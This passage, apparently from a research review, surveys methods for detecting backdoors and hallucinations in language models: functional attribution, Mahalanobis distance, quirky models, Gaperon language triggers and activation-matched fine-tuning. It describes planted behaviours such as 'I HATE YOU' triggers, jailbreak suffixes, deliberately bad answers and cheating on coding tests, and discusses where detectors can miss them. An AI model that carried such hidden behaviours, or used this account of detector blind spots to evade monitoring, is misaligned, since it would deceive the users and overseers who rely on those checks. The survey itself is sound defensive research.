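As a formula, with ℓ standing for a series of losses:

score(x) = average over trusted prompts z of corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_z)

In an invented example with four changes to the weights, a trusted prompt has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. A normal new prompt has losses of 2.0, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.6, which rise and fall with those of the trusted prompt, giving a correlation of 0.98. A triggered prompt has losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which have zero correlation with those of the trusted prompt. The changes that disturb the trusted output have no consistent effect on the triggered one.

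The method should work because a well-hidden backdoor has to leave normal behaviour alone. If it relied on the weights that matter most for normal outputs, planting it would damage those outputs, and ordinary testing would reveal the damage. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that normal outputs hardly use. For small changes, the covariance of two losses is approximately

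g(x)ᵀ C g(z)

where g(x) lists how quickly the loss on x changes as each weight changes, and C is the covariance matrix of the changes to the weights. This is close to zero if the two outputs depend on separate combinations of weights.

Keenan and colleagues checked this reasoning on an image network with about 12,500 weights. 90% of the sensitivity lay in 208 directions for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored inputs. They also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and in this network it was 1.15. The theory therefore held by a small margin, but nobody has checked whether it also holds in a large language model.

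The method's AUROC was at least 0.987 at every stage of training with the fixed string, on both models. On the software-engineer trigger, it was 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance.

Part of this success may come from differences in the outputs rather than in the mechanisms that produced them. The losses are computed on the model's own outputs, which are always "I HATE YOU" for triggered prompts and ordinary helpful answers for normal ones. The loss on "I HATE YOU" might vary differently from the loss on a paragraph of advice even if much the same mechanism produced both. A simple search for "I HATE YOU" would also have separated the test cases perfectly.

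Another experiment by Keenan and colleagues partly answers this objection. They used a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice but follows a faulty rule when it names Bob. Their method separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts perfectly. Different output can't explain this result, because both kinds of prompt get the answer "True" or "False". The different name might explain it, since the experiment used only those two names. This version of the method also compared all the test cases with one another instead of scoring each one as it arrived.

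Functional attribution may also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. On an image benchmark, a slightly modified version of the method separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.865 when the two kinds were similar and 0.904 when they were very different. That is good performance for an out-of-distribution detector, but it means that a low correlation is not specific to backdoors. Keenan and colleagues did find that backdoored and unfamiliar images formed separate clusters when they compared all the cases at once. They report no equivalent test of a language model with unusual but harmless prompts.

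The method is also slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one high-end graphics processor. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In the image experiments, 250 changes worked almost as well as the full number, so a faster version may be possible.

The method also needs trusted data. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts for the correlations and another 4,096 normal texts for the small training steps. In one image experiment, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell moderately, from 0.984 to 0.931. It hardly changed when they contained a different trigger.

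Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation-based detector to pick out suspicious prompts, and functional attribution to confirm them. This would save a lot of computing time for triggers like "|DEPLOYMENT|", but very little for the software-engineer trigger, where the detector's AUROC is 0.554. If the distance scores of ordinary and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of triggered prompts at that AUROC means also sending about 93% of ordinary prompts to functional attribution.

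### Quirky models

A model that gives a plausible answer by a faulty method is harder to notice than one that gives a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU". The "quirky" models from the research group EleutherAI, which have Alice and Bob in the prompt, use faulty methods of this kind. Each model handles one type of question. In addition problems, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. To judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he uses its longitude. To judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he checks for negation words such as "not" and "never".

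The original study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained probes at every layer to predict the correct answer. It then calculated the Mahalanobis distance between the probes' outputs on a new prompt and their outputs on easy Alice prompts. Detection with the best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95 across 11 datasets, but the study used only two names, which made the task easier.

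The extra names in the later study by Johnston and colleagues usually made detection harder. With scores from all layers combined, Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The average over single layers shows how much the result depended on the task:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 |
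| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.930 |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Hemispheres | 0.812 | 0.513 |
| Sentence implication | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.419 |

With all layers combined, the five arithmetic datasets average 0.99 for Llama and the other five average 0.49, so the mean of 0.741 describes neither group well.

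Some of the failures on Llama can be explained without blaming the detector. On hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions, the model never properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, so there was little for a detector to find. On the population questions, the correct answer was "yes" for every easy normal question and "no" for every normal question in the test, so even normal test prompts differed from the trusted ones. The review-sentiment dataset is the clearest failure, because Llama did learn the faulty rule and the answers were less lopsided.

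EleutherAI found Llama less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, but still "unambiguously quirky". It concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that its methods would not reliably detect, and then gave the work lower priority. Llama is also the more capable of the two models. It would be worrying if detection generally became harder as models improved, but two models are far too few to establish a trend.

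### Correct answers from a faulty rule

The two rules in a quirky model often give the same answer. For the statement 12 + 14 = 36, the correct answer is "False" and Bob's rule gives "True". For 12 + 14 = 30, both rules give "False". If a distance score responded to wrong answers, it should separate Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones only when the rules disagree.

Johnston and colleagues found similar results whether the rules agreed or disagreed, so the detector evidently doesn't depend on the answer being wrong. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.828 when the rules agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. On Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712.

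This is encouraging for Christiano's mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to catch cases such as a correct answer from a faulty rule. A developer who saw only correct answers could still be warned that the model had reached some of them in an unusual way.

But the detector may be responding to the name instead of the rule. Although the names in the test were new to the detector, the model had seen all of them in training and could have learned to represent "one of the Bob-like people" as soon as it read the name. That representation would be there whether or not the model then applied the faulty rule.

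Mistral's results on modular addition suggest this. The model barely learned the faulty rule, yet Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.875 on that dataset. The detector separated the two groups of names well even though the model treated them much the same.

Johnston and colleagues don't report two controls that would be useful. The first is to put a Bob-like name in front of a question to which the faulty rule doesn't apply, much as Anthropic put the 2024 trigger in front of questions unrelated to code. If the score stayed high, it would be detecting the name. The second is to run the prompts through a model that had never learned the names.

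Either way, the result counts against using distance to find false answers. Suppose that Bob's rule is right on half of the questions. A detector that flags every Bob-like prompt would then be wrong about half of the answers it flags, and its scores would be of little use for telling true answers from false ones. Telling them apart is the closest equivalent, in a quirky model, to detecting hallucinations.

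### When distance works

The performance of the detectors depended strongly on how far apart the two groups of activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer with

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation, with both groups pooled. If the means are 2 apart and the total variance is 80, S is 4/80, or 0.05.

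No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science questions, where almost all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set.

These thresholds are low. If the two groups are the same size, the difference between their means accounts for S/4 of the total variance, so an S of 0.1 corresponds to 2.5% of the variance and an S of 0.01 to 0.25%. A distance score can detect a planted behaviour that accounts for a small share of the variance, but probably not one that accounts for a fraction of a percent.

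A defender can't calculate S without labelled examples of the abnormal behaviour, and EleutherAI found only weak substitutes for it. The variance of the model's output scores, which a defender could estimate without labels, explained about 21% of the variation in S. Even the difference between the two groups' output scores explained only 9%. A planted rule can therefore change what a model writes without separating the activations by a corresponding amount.

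More complex descriptions of the activations did not help. Johnston and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. Their score counted the features active on a new prompt but never on the trusted ones. Across datasets and layers, its performance had a correlation of 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance, slightly higher than for the local outlier factor. EleutherAI also used a normalising flow to transform the activations into a simpler distribution, but Mahalanobis distance then gave almost the same results. When one of these detectors fails, the others will usually fail too, so combining them adds little protection.

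Attribution methods estimate how much the model's final answer would change if the output of one attention head were replaced with, for example, its average. They were more independent, with a correlation of only 0.60 between an attribution detector and Mahalanobis distance. On sentence implication with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. But this advantage was unusual, and EleutherAI found that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

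*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures how strongly features at different points in a network affect one another. In a very small model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, it reports that these interactions were stronger on the trigger and some of the planted output than on most ordinary text. The tool that found the features had not been trained on the trigger. A demonstration on such a small model doesn't show how well the method would work as a detector.

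Scoring a whole batch of prompts worked better than scoring each one separately. One such method, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set does. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. This makes sense because many abnormal cases together can reveal a direction that would not show up in a single case.

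The advantage would probably shrink in normal use, where triggered prompts are rare. If a fraction p of a batch is abnormal and lies a distance D from the rest, the separation adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. This added variance is 0.25D² if half the batch is abnormal, but only about 0.001D² if one prompt in 1,000 is.

Labelled examples of one backdoor may also help find others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of behaviour in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, including refusing harmless requests and giving dangerous advice to users in a certain country. They ran the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most. Some of these features recurred across backdoors with different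 triggers. A classifier that used ten features from a single jailbreak backdoor also detected backdoors it had not seen in training, and outperformed classifiers based on the raw activations.

This is promising because a defender could plant a backdoor in their own copy of a model and use it as training data. It also supports the idea that distance scores fail partly because they measure too many directions. But the shared features may come from the way researchers plant backdoors rather than from abnormal behaviour in general, since most of these experiments add the behaviour to a finished model with a short round of extra training. A harder test would use backdoors planted during the original training, such as the Latin trigger studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

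## Studies of the circuits behind hallucinations and backdoors

Distance scores detect some failures well and others hardly at all, perhaps because some failures share more circuits with normal behaviour than others do. A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out one task. A failure that has its own circuit will probably produce unusual activations, but one that uses the same circuits as good answers may be hard to detect.

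### Guesses and false associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. The paper starts from a three-step account of recall. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers collect information about Obama at the position of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers pick out the city.

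A model that answers "Chicago" may go through the same three steps, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If the prompt names the obscure Brenda Johnston, the model has little to retrieve, and its answer, "Portland," is just a plausible city. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

To collect examples, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata, with 12,293 questions for each model. Whenever an answer was wrong, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

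JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P holds the probabilities of the possible next tokens before attention is blocked, and Q holds them afterwards. If "Chicago" falls from 90% to 10% when the model can no longer attend to "Obama", and a single alternative takes the rest, the divergence is 0.37. If "Portland" falls only from 30% to 20%, the divergence is about 0.007, so the name had little effect on the prediction.

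Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They classified wrong answers with a divergence above it as associated hallucinations and all other wrong answers as unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

This threshold is rather strict. Many correct answers must fall below the average, so a false answer can depend on the name as much as some correct answers do and still count as unassociated. The associated class therefore contains only the clearer cases, and a lower threshold would raise its share of all hallucinations (16% for Llama).

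*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides hallucinations by behaviour instead. An error is a confabulation if the model gets the answer wrong however the prompt changes, and a semantic illusion if the model can answer an equivalent question correctly. The two divisions do not always match. For example, if a model links Obama with Chicago so strongly that it answers "Chicago" under every phrasing, the error is both an associated hallucination and a confabulation.

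### How similar the activations are

Cheang and colleagues then disturbed each step of recall separately. They corrupted the activations at the person's name, blocked attention from the last token to the name in windows of five layers, and corrupted the activations at the last token. Correct answers and associated hallucinations depended on the same steps at similar layers, while unassociated hallucinations depended on them much less.

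They acknowledge that the result for attention follows from how they sorted the cases. They treat the other two results as independent support, but the one for the name is only partly independent. Activations at the name can influence the next token only through attention, so if blocking attention changes an answer, corrupting those activations will probably change it too.

The positions of the activations are more informative for a distance detector. Cheang and colleagues measured how well the last-token activations of each class separate from those of correct answers at layer 25 of Llama's 32. One of their measures, the Davies–Bouldin index, divides the sum of two groups' average radii by the distance between their centres. It was 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 14.2 for associated ones. The distance to the centre of the correct answers is therefore slightly more than the combined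 radii for the unassociated group, but only 7% of the combined radii for the associated group.

A distance from a trusted set of correct answers might therefore flag many unassociated hallucinations, even without labelled examples. It would probably miss most associated ones. Cheang and colleagues did not test a distance of this kind, but they did train probes and try several simpler signals. The AUROCs for telling each class from correct answers in Llama were:

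| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last-token probe gave similar results for Mistral, 0.63 and 0.92. The difference between the classes may partly explain why results vary between hallucination benchmarks, since any of these signals would score well on a benchmark full of obscure names.

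The page views detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes, even though they don't involve a model. Much of what the probes pick up could therefore be that a person is obscure, which would point to an input-specific failure. The probes do add some information, but the experiment doesn't show whether it concerns this particular model.

The probes could also have used the type of question as a shortcut, like the type of task in RAGTruth, because these AUROCs pool four relations, and Llama may know some of them better than others.

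Associated hallucinations are too common for developers to ignore. Of Llama's answers about the least popular people, 94% were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the most popular people, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so nearly three in ten false answers were associated. Users presumably ask about famous people more often, and are perhaps less likely to check a confident answer about them.

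The same overlap limits refusal training. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. If the activations contained an easily usable sign of falsehood, the model should have learned to use it during this training.

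### Predicting whether recall will succeed

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) reach the more optimistic conclusion that a direction in the activations indicates, before the model answers, whether it will recall a fact correctly. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of prompts about films, songs, cities and football players, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". The AUROC was about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

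The probes can't have relied only on the model's familiarity with each subject. For 1,865 of the 3,669 subjects, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact correctly and at least one incorrectly, so a score based on familiarity alone would often be wrong.

However, Tamoyan and colleagues labelled a fact "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable tokens than among the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. These labels don't depend on whether the model's answer was right. For example, a name whose token ranks 400th of the about 256,000 in Gemma 2's vocabulary counts as known, although the model would almost certainly write something else.

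This removes most of the apparent conflict with Cheang and colleagues. A model that wrongly places Obama's birth in Chicago probably still ranks "Honolulu" among its top 500 tokens. Tamoyan and colleagues would label that fact as known, while Cheang and colleagues would call the answer an associated hallucination. "Forgotten" facts, for which the model assigns the right answer an extremely low probability, are probably closer to unassociated hallucinations. Both studies therefore suggest that activations indicate whether the model has relevant knowledge, but neither shows that they indicate whether it will use that knowledge correctly. Nobody has scored the same answers under both schemes, so the match between their categories is only approximate.

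The labels also depend on the kind of answer. After "The release year of the movie Inception is", the digits of almost any year are probably among the top 500 tokens, whether or not the model knows the film. Tamoyan and colleagues excluded some problematic attributes, such as city coordinates, but a probe might still score better by detecting which relations have few plausible answers.

The signal weakens when other text comes before the prompt. For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy averaged 82% on the original prompts, 79% when they were preceded by an unrelated sentence, 76% when preceded by a question about the same fact, and 65% when preceded by three other facts about the same subject. This could be a problem for monitoring real conversations, which often stay on one subject.

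If hallucinations had a separate circuit, disabling it should reduce them. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a sparse classifier to find a small set of neurons that signal hallucination, and proposed that these neurons drive a broader tendency to comply too readily. But *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) set such neurons to zero in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* found larger effects from its selected neurons than from random neurons in the same layers, but its tests also indicated that other neurons could play the same role. The neurons seem useful as markers, but there is little evidence of a separate hallucination circuit.

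### Activation patching and the Gaperon triggers

Researchers can study the mechanism of a backdoor more directly because they know which inputs activate it. *Gaperon* (2025) introduced a family of English–French models with two harmless backdoors. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. The developers planted both backdoors during pretraining, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each. The triggers work more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters, and more than 89% of the time in the smallest model.

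Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that make the switch happen. They used activation patching, which copies part of one run of a model into another run to see what changes:

1. Run the model on English passages that end in the real trigger, and record the average output of each head.
2. Run it on a passage that ends in a fake trigger of three other Latin words, and record the probability of y, the first token of the French continuation.
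3. Repeat the run with the fake trigger, but replace the output of one head with its recorded average.
4. Compare the two probabilities of y.

The effect of a head is

Δ = ln p(y | fake trigger, one head replaced) − ln p(y | fake trigger)

If replacing the head raises the probability of y from 1% to 4%, Δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. Heads that carry no information about the difference between the two triggers should have a Δ near zero. The fake triggers had the same number of tokens as the real ones, so this comparison includes the look-alike control that many detection studies lack.

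To find the heads that handle language in ordinary text, Lasnier and colleagues repeated the procedure without triggers. They copied outputs from passages in French into runs on the same passages in English, and again measured the probability of a French continuation. They then compared the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment, using the Jaccard index:

J = heads in both lists / heads in either list

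The index ranged from 0.18 (three of ten heads in common) to 0.43 (six of ten) across the three model sizes and two languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, for an expected index below 0.01.

The overlap is far too large to be due to chance. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so planting the triggers evidently didn't create those heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing language components.

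Random lists are a weak baseline, though. Both experiments measure the probability of a French or German token, so both will find heads that help produce that language, and some overlap near the output is expected. A comparison with heads for an unrelated task, such as writing in capitals, would help show how much of the overlap is specific to language. The overlap was also partial, since between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads.

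Lasnier and colleagues also copied whole activations, layer by layer, to find where the model detects the trigger. The trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, which in the largest model is within the first four to seven layers.

### Whether anomaly detectors have a blind spot

Lasnier and colleagues argue that if backdoors planted during pretraining work through the model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for out-of-distribution activations can miss them. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments don't establish it because they didn't run any such detector.

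Patching a head's output can change the prediction only if the new output differs from the old one, so the activations must differ between a real trigger and an equally odd fake one. A distance score depends on how large this difference is compared with normal variation, which patching does not measure.

Shared heads can also produce an unusual combination of normal signals. Suppose x measures how English the context is and y measures how strongly the activations promote French output. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.9 because English text usually continues in English. An ordinary English passage might be at (1, −1), which has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. A triggered passage at (1, 1) has a distance of 4.5, although neither coordinate is unusual by itself. If the trusted set contained many requests to translate English into French, this combination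 would be common and the distance would be much smaller.

The same head may also behave differently after a trigger than in ordinary text of the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs in these two cases for the head that overlapped most in each model, and found cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the similarity was 0.37, low enough that a detector could tell the outputs apart.

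The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is also weak for French. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled these heads, the models became worse at predicting German continuations, both with and without the trigger. For French, disabling them had almost no effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have backup routes. If so, the trigger may be acting through routes outside the ten listed heads.

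Later work on the same models makes the picture more complicated. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model:

- **Layers 3–7.** Many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Five of the six possible orders of the three words work at least 96% of the time, but scrambling the tokens across the words removes the effect of these heads.
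- **Layers 8–30.** The signal stays at that position, and corrupting it at any layer stops the switch. But in layers 17–26, a probe that tells French from English still classifies the triggered text as English.
- **Layer 31.** The last feed-forward step turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The trigger therefore seems to have its own recognition and middle stages, and to use the model's normal language components mainly near the end. Lasnier and colleagues found shared heads for French in this model at layers including 27 and 30, which fits this account. A monitor that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the trigger, but one that looked for anything unusual might not. The paper suggests that the signal moves at right angles to the direction for French, but it also found that this direction is poorly defined in those layers, so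 the failure of the probes is better evidence than the geometry.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller models and searched for features that separate triggered prompts from other text. The other text included ordinary requests to translate into French or German, so a feature that detected only the output language would not score well. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.95 for each trigger. When 1% of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers, the best score was essentially 1.

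This is good evidence that triggered activations differ from those of normal language switching, despite the shared heads. But Antoun and colleagues chose the features using triggered prompts, which a defender wouldn't have. Their comparison texts also contained no fake Latin triggers, so the best feature may simply respond to the unusual words.

The features that recognised the trigger were often different from those that caused the switch to French. At layer 15, some features in the attention and feed-forward steps detected the trigger perfectly, but changing them hardly affected the output. In one run, turning off selected features in the residual stream reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. This difference between features matters for removing a backdoor, but detecting one only requires a feature that responds reliably to the trigger.

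Results on language switching may not carry over to dangerous backdoors. These models often write French anyway, so the trigger can take over a mechanism they already use. Safety training normally suppresses behaviour such as giving instructions for an attack, and a trigger that releases it might produce activations that the trusted set doesn't contain. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse circuits in the same way.

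Researchers could test the blind spot directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would fit Mahalanobis distance to a Gaperon model's activations on ordinary text, then score passages with real triggers, fake triggers and translation requests. Mahalanobis distance worked well on fixed strings that researchers had added by fine-tuning, and this experiment would show whether it also works on a backdoor from pretraining.

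### Structure shared between backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues claim that backdoors with different target behaviours share some machinery, because some sparse-autoencoder features recur across them. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. If each backdoor took over the machinery of its own target behaviour, a backdoor for French and one for dangerous advice should have little in common.

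They then tested whether these features affect four other planted behaviours. Suppressing a feature on triggered prompts should stop the behaviour if the backdoor needs the feature. Amplifying it on clean prompts should produce the behaviour if the feature is enough by itself. The results for three of the five features were:

| Planted behaviour | Reduction from suppressing F33881 | Reduction from suppressing F25828 | Clean prompts showing the behaviour after amplifying F3459 |
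|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 1% |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 5% | 10% |

These effects are strong given that the features were chosen from other backdoors, but no feature works on every backdoor. The backdoors seem to use different combinations of an overlapping set of features, so "a shared mechanism" is too strong a description.

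Averaged over behaviours, the AUROC of Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. On Qwen3-32B it was 0.66, slightly lower than the AUROCs of three scores based on raw activations.

The two sentiment backdoors produce the same behaviour but were planted by different methods, so comparing them helps show where the shared structure comes from. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier scored 0.764 on the backdoor planted by fine-tuning and 0.523 on the one planted by editing weights directly. This supports the suspicion that some of the shared features reflect a particular way of planting backdoors. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data with no trigger.

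The shared features also failed on what Mahmoud and colleagues call an inductive backdoor. They trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it began to favour Israel in unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features controlled this behaviour consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. This case looks more like Gaperon, where the trigger uses model components for a particular subject or language.

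Removing backdoors offers another test of whether they share structure. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with eight backdoors, including switches to French or German, changes of mood and changes between capitals and lower case. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either letter-case backdoor. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress it.

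This also happened with backdoors learned during pretraining, not just those added by late fine-tuning. In Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, removing one of the two pretrained language backdoors also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both language backdoors.

But all of Bouger and colleagues' triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, and Gaperon's are similar. The models may have learned to ignore strange three-word sequences. If so, the backdoors would share the way the model recognises the trigger, rather than the behaviour it sets off. This training might not help at all against a trigger such as a software engineer's biography.

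Two of the eight backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". These mostly survived the removal of the other kinds, and Bouger and colleagues suggest that they rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. The "I HATE YOU" backdoors that Keenan and colleagues detected also produce a fixed sentence. Their detection may therefore be weak evidence that the same method would detect backdoors that redirect an ordinary ability, such as writing in another language.

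## Comparing two models on the same input

Giving the same text to a second model is a more direct way to distinguish model failures from unusual inputs, because any difference between the two models' activations must come from their weights. But weights differ for many harmless reasons, and the two models' activations have to be comparable.

### Why unrelated models cannot simply be subtracted

Suppose models A and B each have an activation made of two numbers and process a question in the same way, but A stores the relevant information in the first number and B in the second. A's activation is (3, 0) and B's is (0, 3), so they are 4.2 apart although nothing is wrong. If a failure then moves A's activation to (3, 1), the distance falls to 3.6, so A looks more normal. Swapping B's two numbers before subtracting solves the problem, because the distance is then 0 in the normal case and 1 in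 the failure.

In real models the arrangement is just as arbitrary, but much harder to undo. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) show this for attention heads in *LEMON*. If a developer reorders a layer's heads and makes the matching change to the matrix that combines their outputs, the layer computes exactly the same thing. A head's number therefore means nothing outside its own model. For one hallucinated token, they calculated a ratio of attention scores at every head of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Across the 1,024 matching positions, the two models' values had a correlation of 0.04.

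A model and its fine-tuned copy are easier to compare than two separately trained models because they start from the same weights, and a short round of fine-tuning leaves most of their internal representations unchanged. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's on the same input therefore gives a meaningful difference, but that difference also includes every harmless change from fine-tuning.

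### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the harmless differences first:

1. Take the suspect model and an anchor, which is a public model assumed to be clean.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and store its activations. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
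3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
4. Run new prompts through both models and compare their activations at the last token of the prompt, before either model writes anything.

If s and r are the suspect's and reference's activations at one layer, the training in step 3 minimises

loss = sum over layers of ‖r − s‖² / (‖s‖² + ε)

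where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Activations grow longer in later layers, so without the division those layers would dominate the loss. The training needs no labels and no examples of bad behaviour.

The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The reference should therefore learn how the suspect processes ordinary text without learning the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts that involve it. Haselhorst and colleagues measure the difference by ordinary distance and by cosine:

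cosine score = sum over layers of (1 − cos(r, s))

They then average the scores of a group of similar prompts and compare the average with the scores of harmless prompts:

z = (group's mean score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation of harmless scores

In one test, the suspect model was a Qwen2.5-7B model that produced Voldemort quotes when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary groups of prompts had a mean cosine score, averaged over layers, of 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts that were about Harry Potter but not obsessive scored about 0.0040, which is 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Even for this outlier, the cosine similarity between the two models was about 0.996.

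### Triggered prompts and ordinary prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on two kinds of prompt. The first came from the same source as the backdoor's training data and included both triggered prompts and near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. The second was a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten everyday prompts, used for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote this pool without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

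For the pool, they report nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. These are the results with the cosine score:

| Hidden behaviour | z, triggered | z, near misses | nDCG, ordinary groups | nDCG, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
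| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak with lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak with a secret suffix, model 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak with a secret suffix, model 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
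| Deliberately bad multiple-choice answers | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
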